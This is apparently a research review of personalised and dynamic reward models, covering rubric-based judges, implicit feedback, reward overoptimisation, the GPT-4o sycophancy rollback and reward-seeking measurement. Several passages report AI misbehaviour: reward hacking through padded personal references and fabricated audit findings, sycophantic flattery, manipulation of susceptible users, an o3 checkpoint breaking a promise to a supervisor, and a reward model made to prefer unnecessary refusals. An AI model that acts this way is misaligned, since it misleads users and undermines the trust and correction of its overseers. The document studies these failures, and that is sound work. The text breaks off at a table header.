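Suppose the short answer scores 2 points higher on average under the user's own rubrics, and the detailed answer scores 1 point higher on average under similar users' rubrics. The short answer wins by 1 point because the two averages count equally, however many rubrics go into each.

| Own rubrics | Similar users' rubrics | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
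|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 16 | 0 | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 32 | 0 | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 | 8 | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 | 16 | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 0 | 8 | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Combining 16 and 8 gives the further gain of about 3 points that the paper reports. This barely beats using 32 of the user's own rubrics, so including similar users mainly saves computation. Scoring the Chatbot Arena test set took 23 minutes instead of 14.

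The last row is also the best evidence that P-GenRM uses information specific to the user. Rubrics from eight similar people did 6 to 8 points worse than a single rubric from the user's own choices, even though averaging should have made them less noisy.

### What P-GenRM had to beat

The strongest alternative was a reward model that used descriptions from SynthesizeMe, the method of Ryan and colleagues. SynthesizeMe has a language model predict which answer a user preferred and explain why, then discards the explanations that led to wrong predictions. It tries ten random subsets of the user's choices and keeps the explanations that best predict other choices by the same user. It then writes a persona from these explanations and picks the most informative past choices to put beside it in the judge's prompt.

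Both methods use a benchmark that Ryan and colleagues built from Chatbot Arena and PRISM. They kept users with at least five comparisons, questions that GPT-4o mini rated as open to personalisation, and pairs on which five judge models disagreed. The pairs are therefore hard by design. With Llama 3.1 8B as the base model, the results were:

| Method | Uses the user's history | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
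|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | No | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Untrained judge with SynthesizeMe | Yes | 61.1% | 54.7% |
| VPL | Yes | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| Ordinary reward model | No | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Ordinary reward model with SynthesizeMe | Yes | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM, one rubric | Yes | 72.7% | 65.3% |

P-GenRM's reported gain of 2.31 points is its average lead over the fifth row across both datasets and two model sizes. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model, trained on these two populations but with no information about individuals, beat most of the personalised methods. Much of the apparent personalisation on this benchmark is therefore knowledge of what the whole group tends to like. P-GenRM's lead on PRISM may also come partly from participants' stated wishes, which its input there can include and which SynthesizeMe does not use.

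A developer with fewer than three of a user's past choices would do better with the ordinary reward model than with P-GenRM. On Chatbot Arena, the ordinary model scored 67.2%, while P-GenRM scored 59.8% with one past choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four.

### What each method needs from the user

| Method | What the user provides | What the AI works out |
|---|---|---|
| PLUS | Past conversations, with or without choices | A general summary |
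| SynthesizeMe | About 5 to 15 choices | A persona and the most telling choices |
| P-GenRM | Three choices and any stated wishes | A persona and rubric for each question |
| PersRM-R1 | One or a few texts they have written | Their writing style |
| Value profiles | Answers to 57 survey questions | Which values bear on the question |

*PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a sample of the user's writing instead of their choices. It trains a reward model to judge how closely an answer matches the sample's style. The good examples are other texts by the same author, or the same text with up to six words replaced by synonyms. The bad examples include texts by other authors and a language model's imitations of the user. The reward model first learns from written comparisons by a larger model, then from a reward of +1 for ranking a pair correctly, 0 for ranking it wrongly and −1 for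 an unreadable verdict. On authors absent from training, it outperformed models of similar size and matched much larger ones, though the main test set had only five authors. The method suits an assistant that drafts someone's emails, but it is a poor guide to what that person wants to read, since someone who writes long emails may still want a three-line answer about fixing a laptop.

A questionnaire takes more effort from the user but doesn't require guessing the reasons for past choices. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, score each person on 19 values, such as achievement and security, relative to that person's own average. For each question, a language model rates every value's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the method multiplies this rating by the person's score. Suppose someone weighing up a risky job offer scores 0.8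 on achievement, 0.4 on caring for others and −0.5 on security, and the relevance ratings are 1, 0.5 and 1. The products are 0.8, 0.2 and −0.5, so the assistant should emphasise achievement and caring and give less weight to security.

This method steers the answers directly, without a reward model, but its results are relevant to how much of a profile a judge should receive. Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured the rank correlation between users' values and those that a judge model found in the answers. It was 0.13 with no profile, 0.29 with the full profile in the prompt and 0.37 with only the selected values. Further training on each value raised it to 0.52 but made the reasoning somewhat worse. Human raters noticed a smaller difference, rating the presence of the selected values at 4.62 on a six-point scale, against 4.44 in ordinary answers. The researchers did not ask whether people preferred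 advice that matched their values.

### Three short answers chosen on a phone

A description based on a few of a user's choices can mislead a judge when the user's situation changes. Suppose someone on a phone asks three questions about a laptop and picks the three-line answer each time. The obvious description is "this user dislikes detail". Next week, at a desk, the same person asks how to reinstall the operating system. A judge given that description may mark down the only answer that explains how to back up files first.

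How far the three choices support the description depends on what other people do on phones. Suppose 30% of users dislike detail and pick the short answer 90% of the time on any device. The other 70% like detail and pick the short answer only 20% of the time at a computer, but 80% of the time on a phone. After three short choices on a phone, the chance that this user dislikes detail is

0.3 × 0.9³ / (0.3 × 0.9³ + 0.7 × 0.8³) ≈ 38%

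The evidence raises the estimate only from 30% to 38%. A system that ignores the phone would use 0.2 instead of 0.8 and arrive at 97%.

P-GenRM writes a new persona for each question, which should help, but its input does not include the device. Sampling sixteen personas would not fix this because all sixteen would be based on the same three choices. Drawing on similar users could make the error worse, since the method matches people by their descriptions and might group this person with people who really do dislike detail. SynthesizeMe tests its explanations on held-out choices, but the wrong explanation would pass if those choices were also made on the phone. PLUS would penalise the summary only if its training data included users who switch between devices.

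The developer could record the device, or wait for a choice made under other conditions. In this example, if the user chose a detailed answer once at a computer, the chance that they dislike detail would fall from 38% to 7%. Asking the user is even faster. The agents in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) keep an explicit memory for each user and ask for clarification before they act on an ambiguous request. Here, it would be enough to ask, "Do you always want short answers, or only on your phone?"

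### Whether descriptions are faithful and users can correct them

A readable description of a user can still be inaccurate. PRISM participants wrote a sentence or two about what they most wanted from a language model, and Ryan and colleagues had GPT-4o mini check whether SynthesizeMe's personas matched those statements. With personas from a 70-billion-parameter model, it found a strong match for 56.1% of users, compared with 46% to 47% when the researchers paired personas with randomly chosen users. The personas contain some information specific to the user, but many would fit almost anyone.

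Even an accurate persona may have little effect on the score. On Chatbot Arena, the 70-billion-parameter judge was 56.7% accurate with no personal information, 53.7% with the persona alone, and 62.0% with selected past choices, whether or not the persona was included. A user who corrected the persona in that system might see almost no change in the scores. The persona was more useful to the 8-billion-parameter judge, whose accuracy rose from 53.7% to 59.2% when it used persona-writing instructions refined with the larger model.

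P-GenRM's rubrics affect its scores, but they may not follow from its analysis. In the moral responsibility example, the analysis describes values as much more important to this user on ethical topics, but the rubric gives values 5 points, half as many as it gives them for music. Someone who read only the analysis would misunderstand how P-GenRM scored the answers.

PLUS rewards summaries for helping its own reward model, not for being true. The summarizer and the reward model could in principle come to use words like "balanced" with meanings that only they share. GPT-4o also improved when given the same summaries, which suggests that the words kept at least some of their ordinary meaning.

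The PLUS paper suggests letting people see their summaries and edit or delete parts, but it did not test this. A test would need to check whether users can spot mistakes and whether their corrections change the scores as intended. If changing "brief" to "detailed" in a summary does not reverse the judge's preference between a short answer and a long one, editing gives users little control.

Some evidence suggests that users' own words help a model predict their choices. In a small test on PRISM, o3 correctly predicted 62.4% of choices with no personal information, 64.0% after inferring a persona from the participant's choices, and 64.2% with the participant's own instructions for the assistant. A sentence from the user was thus about as useful as the inferred persona. Combining the two with the participant's ratings of different qualities raised accuracy to 66.2%.

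### Long answers that only look personal

A policy trained against a personalised reward can learn to draw attention to its use of information about the user. Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, gave Qwen2.5-7B written user profiles and trained it against a Bradley–Terry reward model. The model began ending its answers with a statement that it had considered the user's background, which raised the score without improving the advice.

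In one example, a user asks for hotel restaurants with a tech atmosphere and light meals during a robotics exhibition in Shanghai. The answer addresses her by name, mentions her job and her Tesla, and compares the restaurant's atmosphere to the precision of servo motors. All of these details come from her profile, but almost none of them help her choose a restaurant.

Ordinary accuracy tests barely revealed this problem. On a benchmark of personalised answers, the 14-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model scored 78.7%, and a generative reward model of the same size scored 80.6%. But policies trained against the Bradley–Terry model wrote answers averaging 995 tokens, compared with 409 for those trained against the generative model. The benchmark's fixed pairs probably included few examples of the ways a policy can learn to raise its reward without improving its answers.

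The generative model writes a critique before it scores an answer from −5 to +5 on three qualities:

score = 0.35 × helpfulness + 0.40 × personalisation + 0.25 × naturalness

Suppose the hotel answer gets 2 for helpfulness, 4 for personalisation and −3 for naturalness, for a total of 1.55. A version without the forced references (the name, the car and the closing note) might get 2, 3 and 3, for a total of 2.65, because the gain in naturalness outweighs the lost point for personalisation.

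Critique-Post-Edit also uses the critique to produce better examples. The policy writes several answers, receives a critique of each and revises them. Training then uses all the original answers and a random half of the revisions, with a correction for the fact that the policy wrote the revisions with a critique in its prompt. Zhu and colleagues compared the policies' answers with GPT-4o's, adjusting for length:

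| Training | Win rate against GPT-4o | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward | 51.8% | 995 |
| Generative reward, no revisions | 59.5% | 409 |
| Generative reward with revisions | 64.1% | 447 |

Choosing the highest-scoring half of the revisions instead of a random half lowered the win rate to 57.0%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the policy also needs to learn from poor answers. GPT-4.1 judged the comparisons and agreed with three human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another (kappa 0.71 and 0.70).

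Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a different safeguard in *From Empathy to Personalized Empathy*. Their judge model writes criteria for emotional support from a user's persona and memories, but a separate check for padding and poor quality uses only the question and answer, so a policy cannot satisfy it by mentioning the user's traits. They also combine three main scores with a harmonic mean, which limits how much a high score can offset a low one. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.54, while an ordinary average gives 0.7. The method raised scores by about 20%, including for users with personality types absent from training, but only AI judges graded the answers.

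Neither safeguard can detect a mistaken profile. If the profile wrongly states that the phone user dislikes detail, a critique may advise the policy to cut the backup instructions, and the shorter answer will score higher.

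## Updating the reward during training and after release

An accurate reward model can become misleading as the policy trains, even if users' preferences stay the same. The reward model learned from comparisons between answers that an early version of the policy wrote, and training moves the policy towards answers that those comparisons didn't cover.

### Why a fixed reward model goes stale

Picking answers by their scores favours those whose scores are too high. Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's real quality and an error, and the two vary independently by the same amount. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be only 1 point better than average. The score exaggerates the improvement, but quality still rises. Quality falls once training reaches answers with larger scoring errors. For example, a reward model trained on laptop answers with three to ten steps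 may have learned that more steps are better, and it will keep adding points for an answer with forty.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels for every experiment would have cost too much, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people. It labelled the training pairs for smaller "proxy" reward models. The researchers then optimised policies against the proxies and had the large model score the results. The proxy's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, levelled off and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the large model's score followed

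best-of-N: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors outweigh that benefit. For best-of-N, quality peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples per prompt. Sampling more would make the chosen answers worse. Larger proxies and more training pairs raised the peak. The KL penalty did no better than stopping training early.

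The same rise and fall appears with rubric rewards, and developers still encounter rewards that models can exploit. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviour. They tried two rewards that scored each investigation separately, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. A reward based on comparing two investigations of the same model worked better, though they also had to include models without hidden behaviour to keep false alarms down.

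### Fresh labels on fresh answers

The oldest remedy is to collect human comparisons of the policy's current answers and retrain the reward model on them. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did this roughly every week in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, each time training a new reward model and policy. If the policy has started writing forty-step answers, annotators see some of them and can reject them before they become more common.

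A new round of comparisons covers only the kinds of answers that the policy still writes. After training with a weak drift penalty, nearly every laptop answer is short, so annotators compare short answers with each other, and the reward model learns nothing more about users who want detail. Developers can preserve information about these users by keeping the older pairs in the training data or sampling some answers from earlier policies.

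Generating new answers during training can help even when the reward model stays fixed. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, used one reward model to choose DPO pairs for Llama 3.1 8B. The policy's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 58.6 with answers written before training began, and to 62.6 with answers that the policy wrote during training. The second set-up also sampled eight answers per prompt instead of four, so the timing of the answers may not explain the whole difference.

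### Training the reward model alongside the policy

RLAnything, the system by Wang and colleagues that trains both models together, needs no new human labels. Suppose the policy has to free up disk space on a computer, and attempts this several times. A program checks how each attempt ended and records an outcome, O, of 1 for success or −1 for failure. The reward model judges every step m times. Each time, it reasons in writing and then gives the step a 1, or a −1 if the step contained an error or made no progress. The reward for a step is

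R = O + (λ/m) × (S₁ + … + S_m)

where the S values are the judgements and λ sets their weight. By default, m is 3 and λ is 1. If an attempt fails but two of the three judgements approve of its first step, that step gets −1 + 1/3 = −0.67. With the same judgements in a successful attempt, it gets 1.33. The policy learns by comparing steps at the same position across attempts.

Each judgement also earns a reward, which trains the reward model:

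reward for judgement j = R × S_j

In the failed attempt, the two approvals receive −0.67 each and the objection receives 0.67, so the reward model moves towards the minority view. The average judgement always lies between −1 and 1, so with λ at 1 it can weaken or cancel the outcome but never reverse it. With λ at 4, a two-to-one vote adds or subtracts 1.33, which is enough to reverse the outcome.

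Wang and colleagues tested several values of λ in a text-based game, changing it separately for the reward model and the policy:

| λ | Reward model's accuracy on steps | Reward model's accuracy on outcomes | Policy's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 51.8% | 62.5% | 48.0% |
| 1 | 55.5% | 62.4% | 54.1% |
| 4 | 57.4% | 60.2% | 53.3% |

A stronger language model supplied the correct answers for individual steps, so at the highest setting the reward model agreed more with that model and less with the outcomes.

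The anchor is imperfect because judgements that approve a sensible step are penalised when the attempt fails for other reasons. Averaging over many attempts reduces this problem, but only if some attempts succeed and others fail. A language model therefore rewrites tasks to be easier when the policy succeeds less than 20% of the time and harder when it succeeds more than 80% of the time. Rewriting the tasks raised the final success rate from 55.6% to 60.2% in the game and from 49.6% to 52.1% on computer-use tasks. These gains are at least as large as those from training the reward model.

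A much better reward model may improve the policy only slightly. In coding, the reward model writes tests for the policy's programs. Joint training raised the accuracy of these tests from 27.8% to 73.3% on the LiveBench benchmark, but it raised the policy's accuracy only from 38.8% to 40.0%.

Wang and colleagues also trained a policy on the improved reward model's judgements alone, and it did better than one trained on outcomes alone. They suggest such judgements could replace the checking scripts that people write for computer-use tasks. However, the reward model had learned from those scripts, and without them it could become outdated like any other fixed reward model.

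A toy project shows what can happen when nothing anchors the reward. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) asked the small model Qwen3.5-2B to rate its own answers from 0 to 9, gave it no criteria, and trained it on those ratings. The 60 runs started from the same model but produced models that behaved differently. Some claimed to have feelings, one produced strings of hyphenated words, and another gave itself full marks in the text of its answers.

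No program can check whether a user prefers a three-line answer or a full page. The reward for matters of taste like this has to come from another source, such as the reactions of people using the product.

### Learning from users' next messages

People often reveal what they thought of an answer in their next message. Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations. The model labeled 82% of them neutral, 17% negative and only 1% positive. Most neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer.

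To build training data, the same model sorted messages into five levels of satisfaction. For the laptop question, they might look like this:

| User's next message | Level | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "This is useless." | Explicit rejection | 1 |
| "That menu doesn't exist on my version." | Error correction | 2 |
| "Now write a birthday message." | Neutral | Dropped |
| "Which of those programs can I safely close?" | Positive engagement | 3 |
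| "Thanks, that fixed it." | Explicit satisfaction | 4 |

The reward model, WildReward, learns to predict the chance that an answer's label is above each level, and its score is the expected label:

score = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3)

If these chances are 90%, 60% and 10%, the score is 2.6. This method needs no preference pairs. The reactions are human feedback, but a language model interprets them.

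The final dataset had about 186,000 examples. Because praise is rare, Peng and colleagues also relabelled a neutral message as positive if it closely resembled a positive message within two turns. This added about 12,310 examples. The idea held in 18 of the 20 cases they checked.

Some complaints are unjustified, as when a user objects to a correct refusal. Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b find and correct these, which changed only 572 labels. Without the corrections, the 4-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on requests that a model should refuse, but rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on harmless requests. The corrections therefore also made the reward model more likely to prefer unnecessary refusals.

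The "positive engagement" level is also a doubtful signal, because a follow-up question may show either interest or that the answer left something out. A policy rewarded for such questions could increase its reward by withholding a step that the user is bound to ask about.

WildReward's results were mixed but respectable for a model trained without purpose-made labels. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.7% on the hardest RM-Bench pairs, against 62.8% for the best of eight older reward models, but 86.0% on RewardBench, against 95.1% for the best of them. For a given number of examples, reward models did better when the examples came from ten times as many users. Peng and colleagues trained WildReward only once, on archived conversations, and left regular retraining on new conversations to future work.

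### Correcting for users who rarely react

Many users never comment on an answer, but they may copy it, share it or skip it. These actions are cheap to record and hard to interpret, because people often like an answer without doing anything about it. The method ImplicitRM, from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, assumes that a user copies an answer only if they like it and are also in the habit of copying answers of that kind:

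chance of copying = p × q

where p is the chance that the user likes the answer and q is the chance that they act on it.

Suppose users like 60% of both troubleshooting answers and poems. They copy half of the troubleshooting answers they like but only 5% of the poems. The copying rates are then 30% and 3%, and a reward model that treated every uncopied answer as a failure would wrongly learn that the poems are much worse. ImplicitRM instead estimates the chance that a user liked an answer they did not copy:

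p × (1 − q) / (1 − p × q)

This gives 43% for the troubleshooting answers and 59% for the poems. Each uncopied answer then counts as partly liked and partly disliked, in those proportions. The method alternates between estimating the proportions and updating its models of p and q.

The table shows R², the share of the variation in users' true preferences that each method explained:

| Dataset | Uncopied answers treated as disliked | Best earlier method | ImplicitRM |
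|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The researchers simulated these reactions, using datasets with explicit labels to model which answers users would act on. The simulation also followed the method's assumption that a reaction always means approval, but real users misclick or copy a bad answer to show someone how bad it is.

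The copying rate gives only the product of p and q. A rate of 3% could mean that users like 60% of the poems and copy 5% of those, or that they like 5% and copy 60%. The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased assumes that its estimated proportions are correct. A developer could check the proportions by asking a random sample of users whether they liked the answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

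On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

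OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

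Adding a reward signal can reverse which answer is preferred, even if the existing signal does not change. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20%, the candid answer wins by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If the weights shift to 60% and 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real weights or an experiment that isolates the thumbs signal.

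Before launch, automated evaluations of the model's behaviour found no problems, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI judged that trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial shared the bias of the new training signal. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive user data, and later called this the wrong decision.

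By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to give expert testers' impressions more weight and to let some users try updates early. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily, and it promised users more control over the model's personality. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published that August, describes a further change to the reward. The company scored answers for sycophancy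 and used those scores in training, and the new main model's sycophancy score was nearly two-thirds lower than GPT-4o's.

### Rewards that gain from changing the user

The GPT-4o update appealed to a taste for agreement that many users already had. A system that learns from users' reactions could also gain by changing what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) develop this argument in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In outline, it runs:

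1. People's preferences change, and conversations with an AI system can help to change them.
2. The system's reward at each moment depends on the user's preferences at that moment.
3. Training gives an answer credit for the rewards that follow later, as well as for the immediate one.
4. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others.
5. Training can find behaviour that moves users towards the easier preferences.
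6. Training will therefore tend to favour such behaviour, whether or not users would have agreed to the change.

Suppose a writer wants honest criticism and gives 6 points to each conversation that provides it. Flattery earns only 3 points in each of the first two conversations, but the writer comes to enjoy it and gives it 9 points from then on. Over ten conversations, honest criticism earns 60 points and flattery earns 78. Flattery would have earned only 30 under the writer's original preferences.

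One reply to the third premise is to credit each answer in training only with the user's immediate reaction. Honest criticism then scores 6 points and flattery 3, and flattery scores higher only when the total covers at least five conversations. Carroll and colleagues agree that a shorter horizon can help, but only partly, because influencing the user can also raise the reward within a single conversation. Immediate reactions can also reward flattery that users later regret. OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction addresses that problem, but it could strengthen the incentive to shape what satisfies people.

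Another approach is to judge the model's behaviour by the user's initial preferences. This would remove the reward for creating a taste for flattery, but it would also penalise a good teacher whose student comes to enjoy harder books. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change, and find that each either allows influence people would not want or is too cautious to be useful.

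A sceptic can also doubt the fifth premise, since changing a person's preferences may be much harder than pleasing them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate those who were susceptible. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behave well with everyone else. The experiment shows that models can learn to earn approval through manipulation, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't show how easily real people's preferences change.

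A personalised reward gives the policy another way to raise its score without serving the user better, because the score depends on the user's profile and not directly on the user. The policy could ask leading questions that add "prefers brief answers" to the profile, then get high scores for answers that are easy to write, even if the user's actual preferences have not changed.

### Learning what the grader wants

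A policy may also learn to do whatever it believes will score well, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call "reward-seeking" in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. This differs from exploiting a flawed reward, which a policy can do without any concept of a reward model. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a game-playing AI that steers a boat in circles to collect points. A model could be reward-seeking even when it behaves as intended, for example if it considered faking its test results but did the work properly because it concluded that a grader would notice.

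A model that follows its grader and one that follows its developers act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so good behaviour alone cannot show whether a model is reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader by fine-tuning two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the roles are reversed. The researchers kept these claims out of the prompt because a model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

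A second account of the work, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, defines the measure for any behaviour as

grader gap = rate when the grader wants the behaviour − rate when the grader wants the opposite

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its task without that tool. The models came from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They broke the promise this often:

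| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards finishing, so most of the gap came from the documents about a grader that rewards honesty. The gap also tended to grow over the run when the choice was between harmless coding styles, while the model's preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little. To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to exploit its rewards. That version's average gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

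The trend may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during training. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work in many settings, including reward-seeking. For example, if 1,000 training steps all use one kind of task, the model can practise a trick specific to that task in every step. If the steps are split evenly among 100 kinds of task, it can practise each trick in only 10 steps, but it can still practise working out what the grader rewards in all 1,000. An earlier toy model,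 *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis.

Neither Højmark and colleagues nor van der Weij and colleagues show that changing a reward often makes a policy reward-seeking. But the o3 results suggest caution in judging whether an update has worked, because a reward-seeking policy will behave better as soon as it learns that the reward has changed, even if it would still follow a bad reward later. Training on a wider range of examples may not remove reward-seeking, because a policy that predicts its grader well can score as highly as one that shares the developer's aims.

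The argument about varied tasks could, by extrapolation, extend to rewards that change with the task or user. Habits that suit one standard fail under another, so a model would benefit more often from working out the current standard. Frequent corrections to the reward could also have the opposite effect, by reducing how often the grader's standard differs from what the developer wants.

With a personalised reward, some of this sensitivity is intended, because the policy is supposed to work out what each user wants. Whether the policy serves the user or the grader matters when the profile is wrong, as with the phone user who only seemed to dislike detail. Only a policy that serves the user will still include the backup instructions. Developers could use the grader gap to compare policies trained for the same length of time on fixed and changing rewards.

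## How well dynamic reward models predict what users want

Developers can test a reward model by how often it picks the preferred answer in pairs it did not train on, by how well a language model trained with it performs, or by how satisfied actual users are. Most published figures come from the first test, which has the easiest data to collect. A reward model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

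### How the tests can disagree

Suppose a user with a slow laptop wants a short answer that includes a backup warning. The table gives invented figures for how much this user would value four answers and how two reward models score them:

| Answer | Value to the user | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three lines with a backup warning | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Clear full page | 5 | 5 | 3 |
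| Rambling full page | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| "Restart it." | 1 | 9 | 1 |

If the held-out pairs contain only the first three answers, reward model 1 gets all three comparisons right, while reward model 2 gets two right because it scores the rambling page above the clear one. But reward model 2 produces the better policy, despite being less accurate. A policy trained hard against it will learn to write the three lines with the warning, while one trained hard against reward model 1 will learn to write "Restart it."

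That policy could still disappoint the user, who may want a full page when reinstalling the operating system. A judge model that grades answers against the profile "wants short answers" would still approve the short one.

### A benchmark of personal criteria

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can pick the answer that suits a particular person when both answers are good. Its 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society come from an existing dataset, and each was asked by a different person. The dataset also includes each person's past posts and about five criteria that an answer should meet for them. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that followed the criteria and one that avoided them.

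Five annotators rated two sets of answers from 1 to 5. Both sets averaged at least 4.3 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness. The answers written to follow the personal criteria averaged about 4.9 on those criteria, while the others averaged about 1.5.

In the main test, the reward models were given the question and answers but not the user's profile. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate, with 75.94% on lifestyle questions and an average of 74.6% over the three topics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 70.5%, about the same as the much older InternLM2 7B reward model (70.9%), and GPT-5.1 averaged 67.7%. When given the user's personal criteria, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 98% to 99% of the time. The better answer is therefore clear once the criteria are known, although a user's past posts may not always reveal them.

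Accuracy of 70% without any information about the user is surprisingly high for a test of personalisation. Ma and colleagues explain that personal criteria overlap with what most people want, such as practical advice on talking to a supervisor. The answers that avoided the criteria were also 0.4 to 0.7 points less helpful on average, so a reward model could often choose correctly by judging general quality. Style gives some clues too, since a simple classifier trained on part of the benchmark could tell the two sets apart 61% to 65% of the time using only the frequency of common function words.

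### What happened when profiles were added

Ma and colleagues also trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and four personalised methods on data from Chatbot Arena users. The methods were VPL, PAL, SynthesizeMe and group preference optimisation (GPO), which predicts preferences from a few examples. They tested each with and without a profile, and the figures below are averages over the three topics:

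| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, without and with profile | Llama 3.2 3B, without and with profile |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 59.2% → 61.1% | 70.4% → 68.5% |
| GPO | 64.3% → 65.3% | 64.0% → 66.1% |
| VPL | 64.2% → 66.6% | 54.9% → 56.3% |
| SynthesizeMe | 60.2% → 59.9% | 69.3% → 67.1% |
| PAL | 49.9% → 55.3% | 58.6% → 52.7% |

Without profiles, PAL performed at chance on the 8B model, and the other personalised methods scored below Gemini, Claude, GPT-5.1 and InternLM2 7B. On the 3B model, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model without profiles beat every personalised method. Profiles helped most methods on the 8B model but hurt three of the five on the 3B model.

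This is weak evidence against the personalised methods, because each person in the benchmark asked one question and made no choices, so the methods lacked the data they normally learn from. PAL, for example, usually learns a user's weights from that user's choices, but here a network predicted them from text. The paper also describes the test without profiles inconsistently. One appendix says the models had no profile, while another says the Bradley–Terry model kept some information about the user and lost only a written persona.

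Profiles did not automatically help general reward models either. Adding ten of the user's past posts to the input lowered the models' accuracy. Ma and colleagues trained a separate model to turn the posts into likely criteria for the current question. Giving those criteria to the reward models recovered the lost accuracy and often raised it above the score without a profile. Part of the difficulty is therefore working out what a user's history implies for a new question.

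### Whether the scores predict better policies

Ma and colleagues used six of the general reward models to improve a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They tried best-of-16 selection and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. A judge model then scored the policy's answers against each user's criteria:

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 score | PPO score |
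|---|---|---|---|
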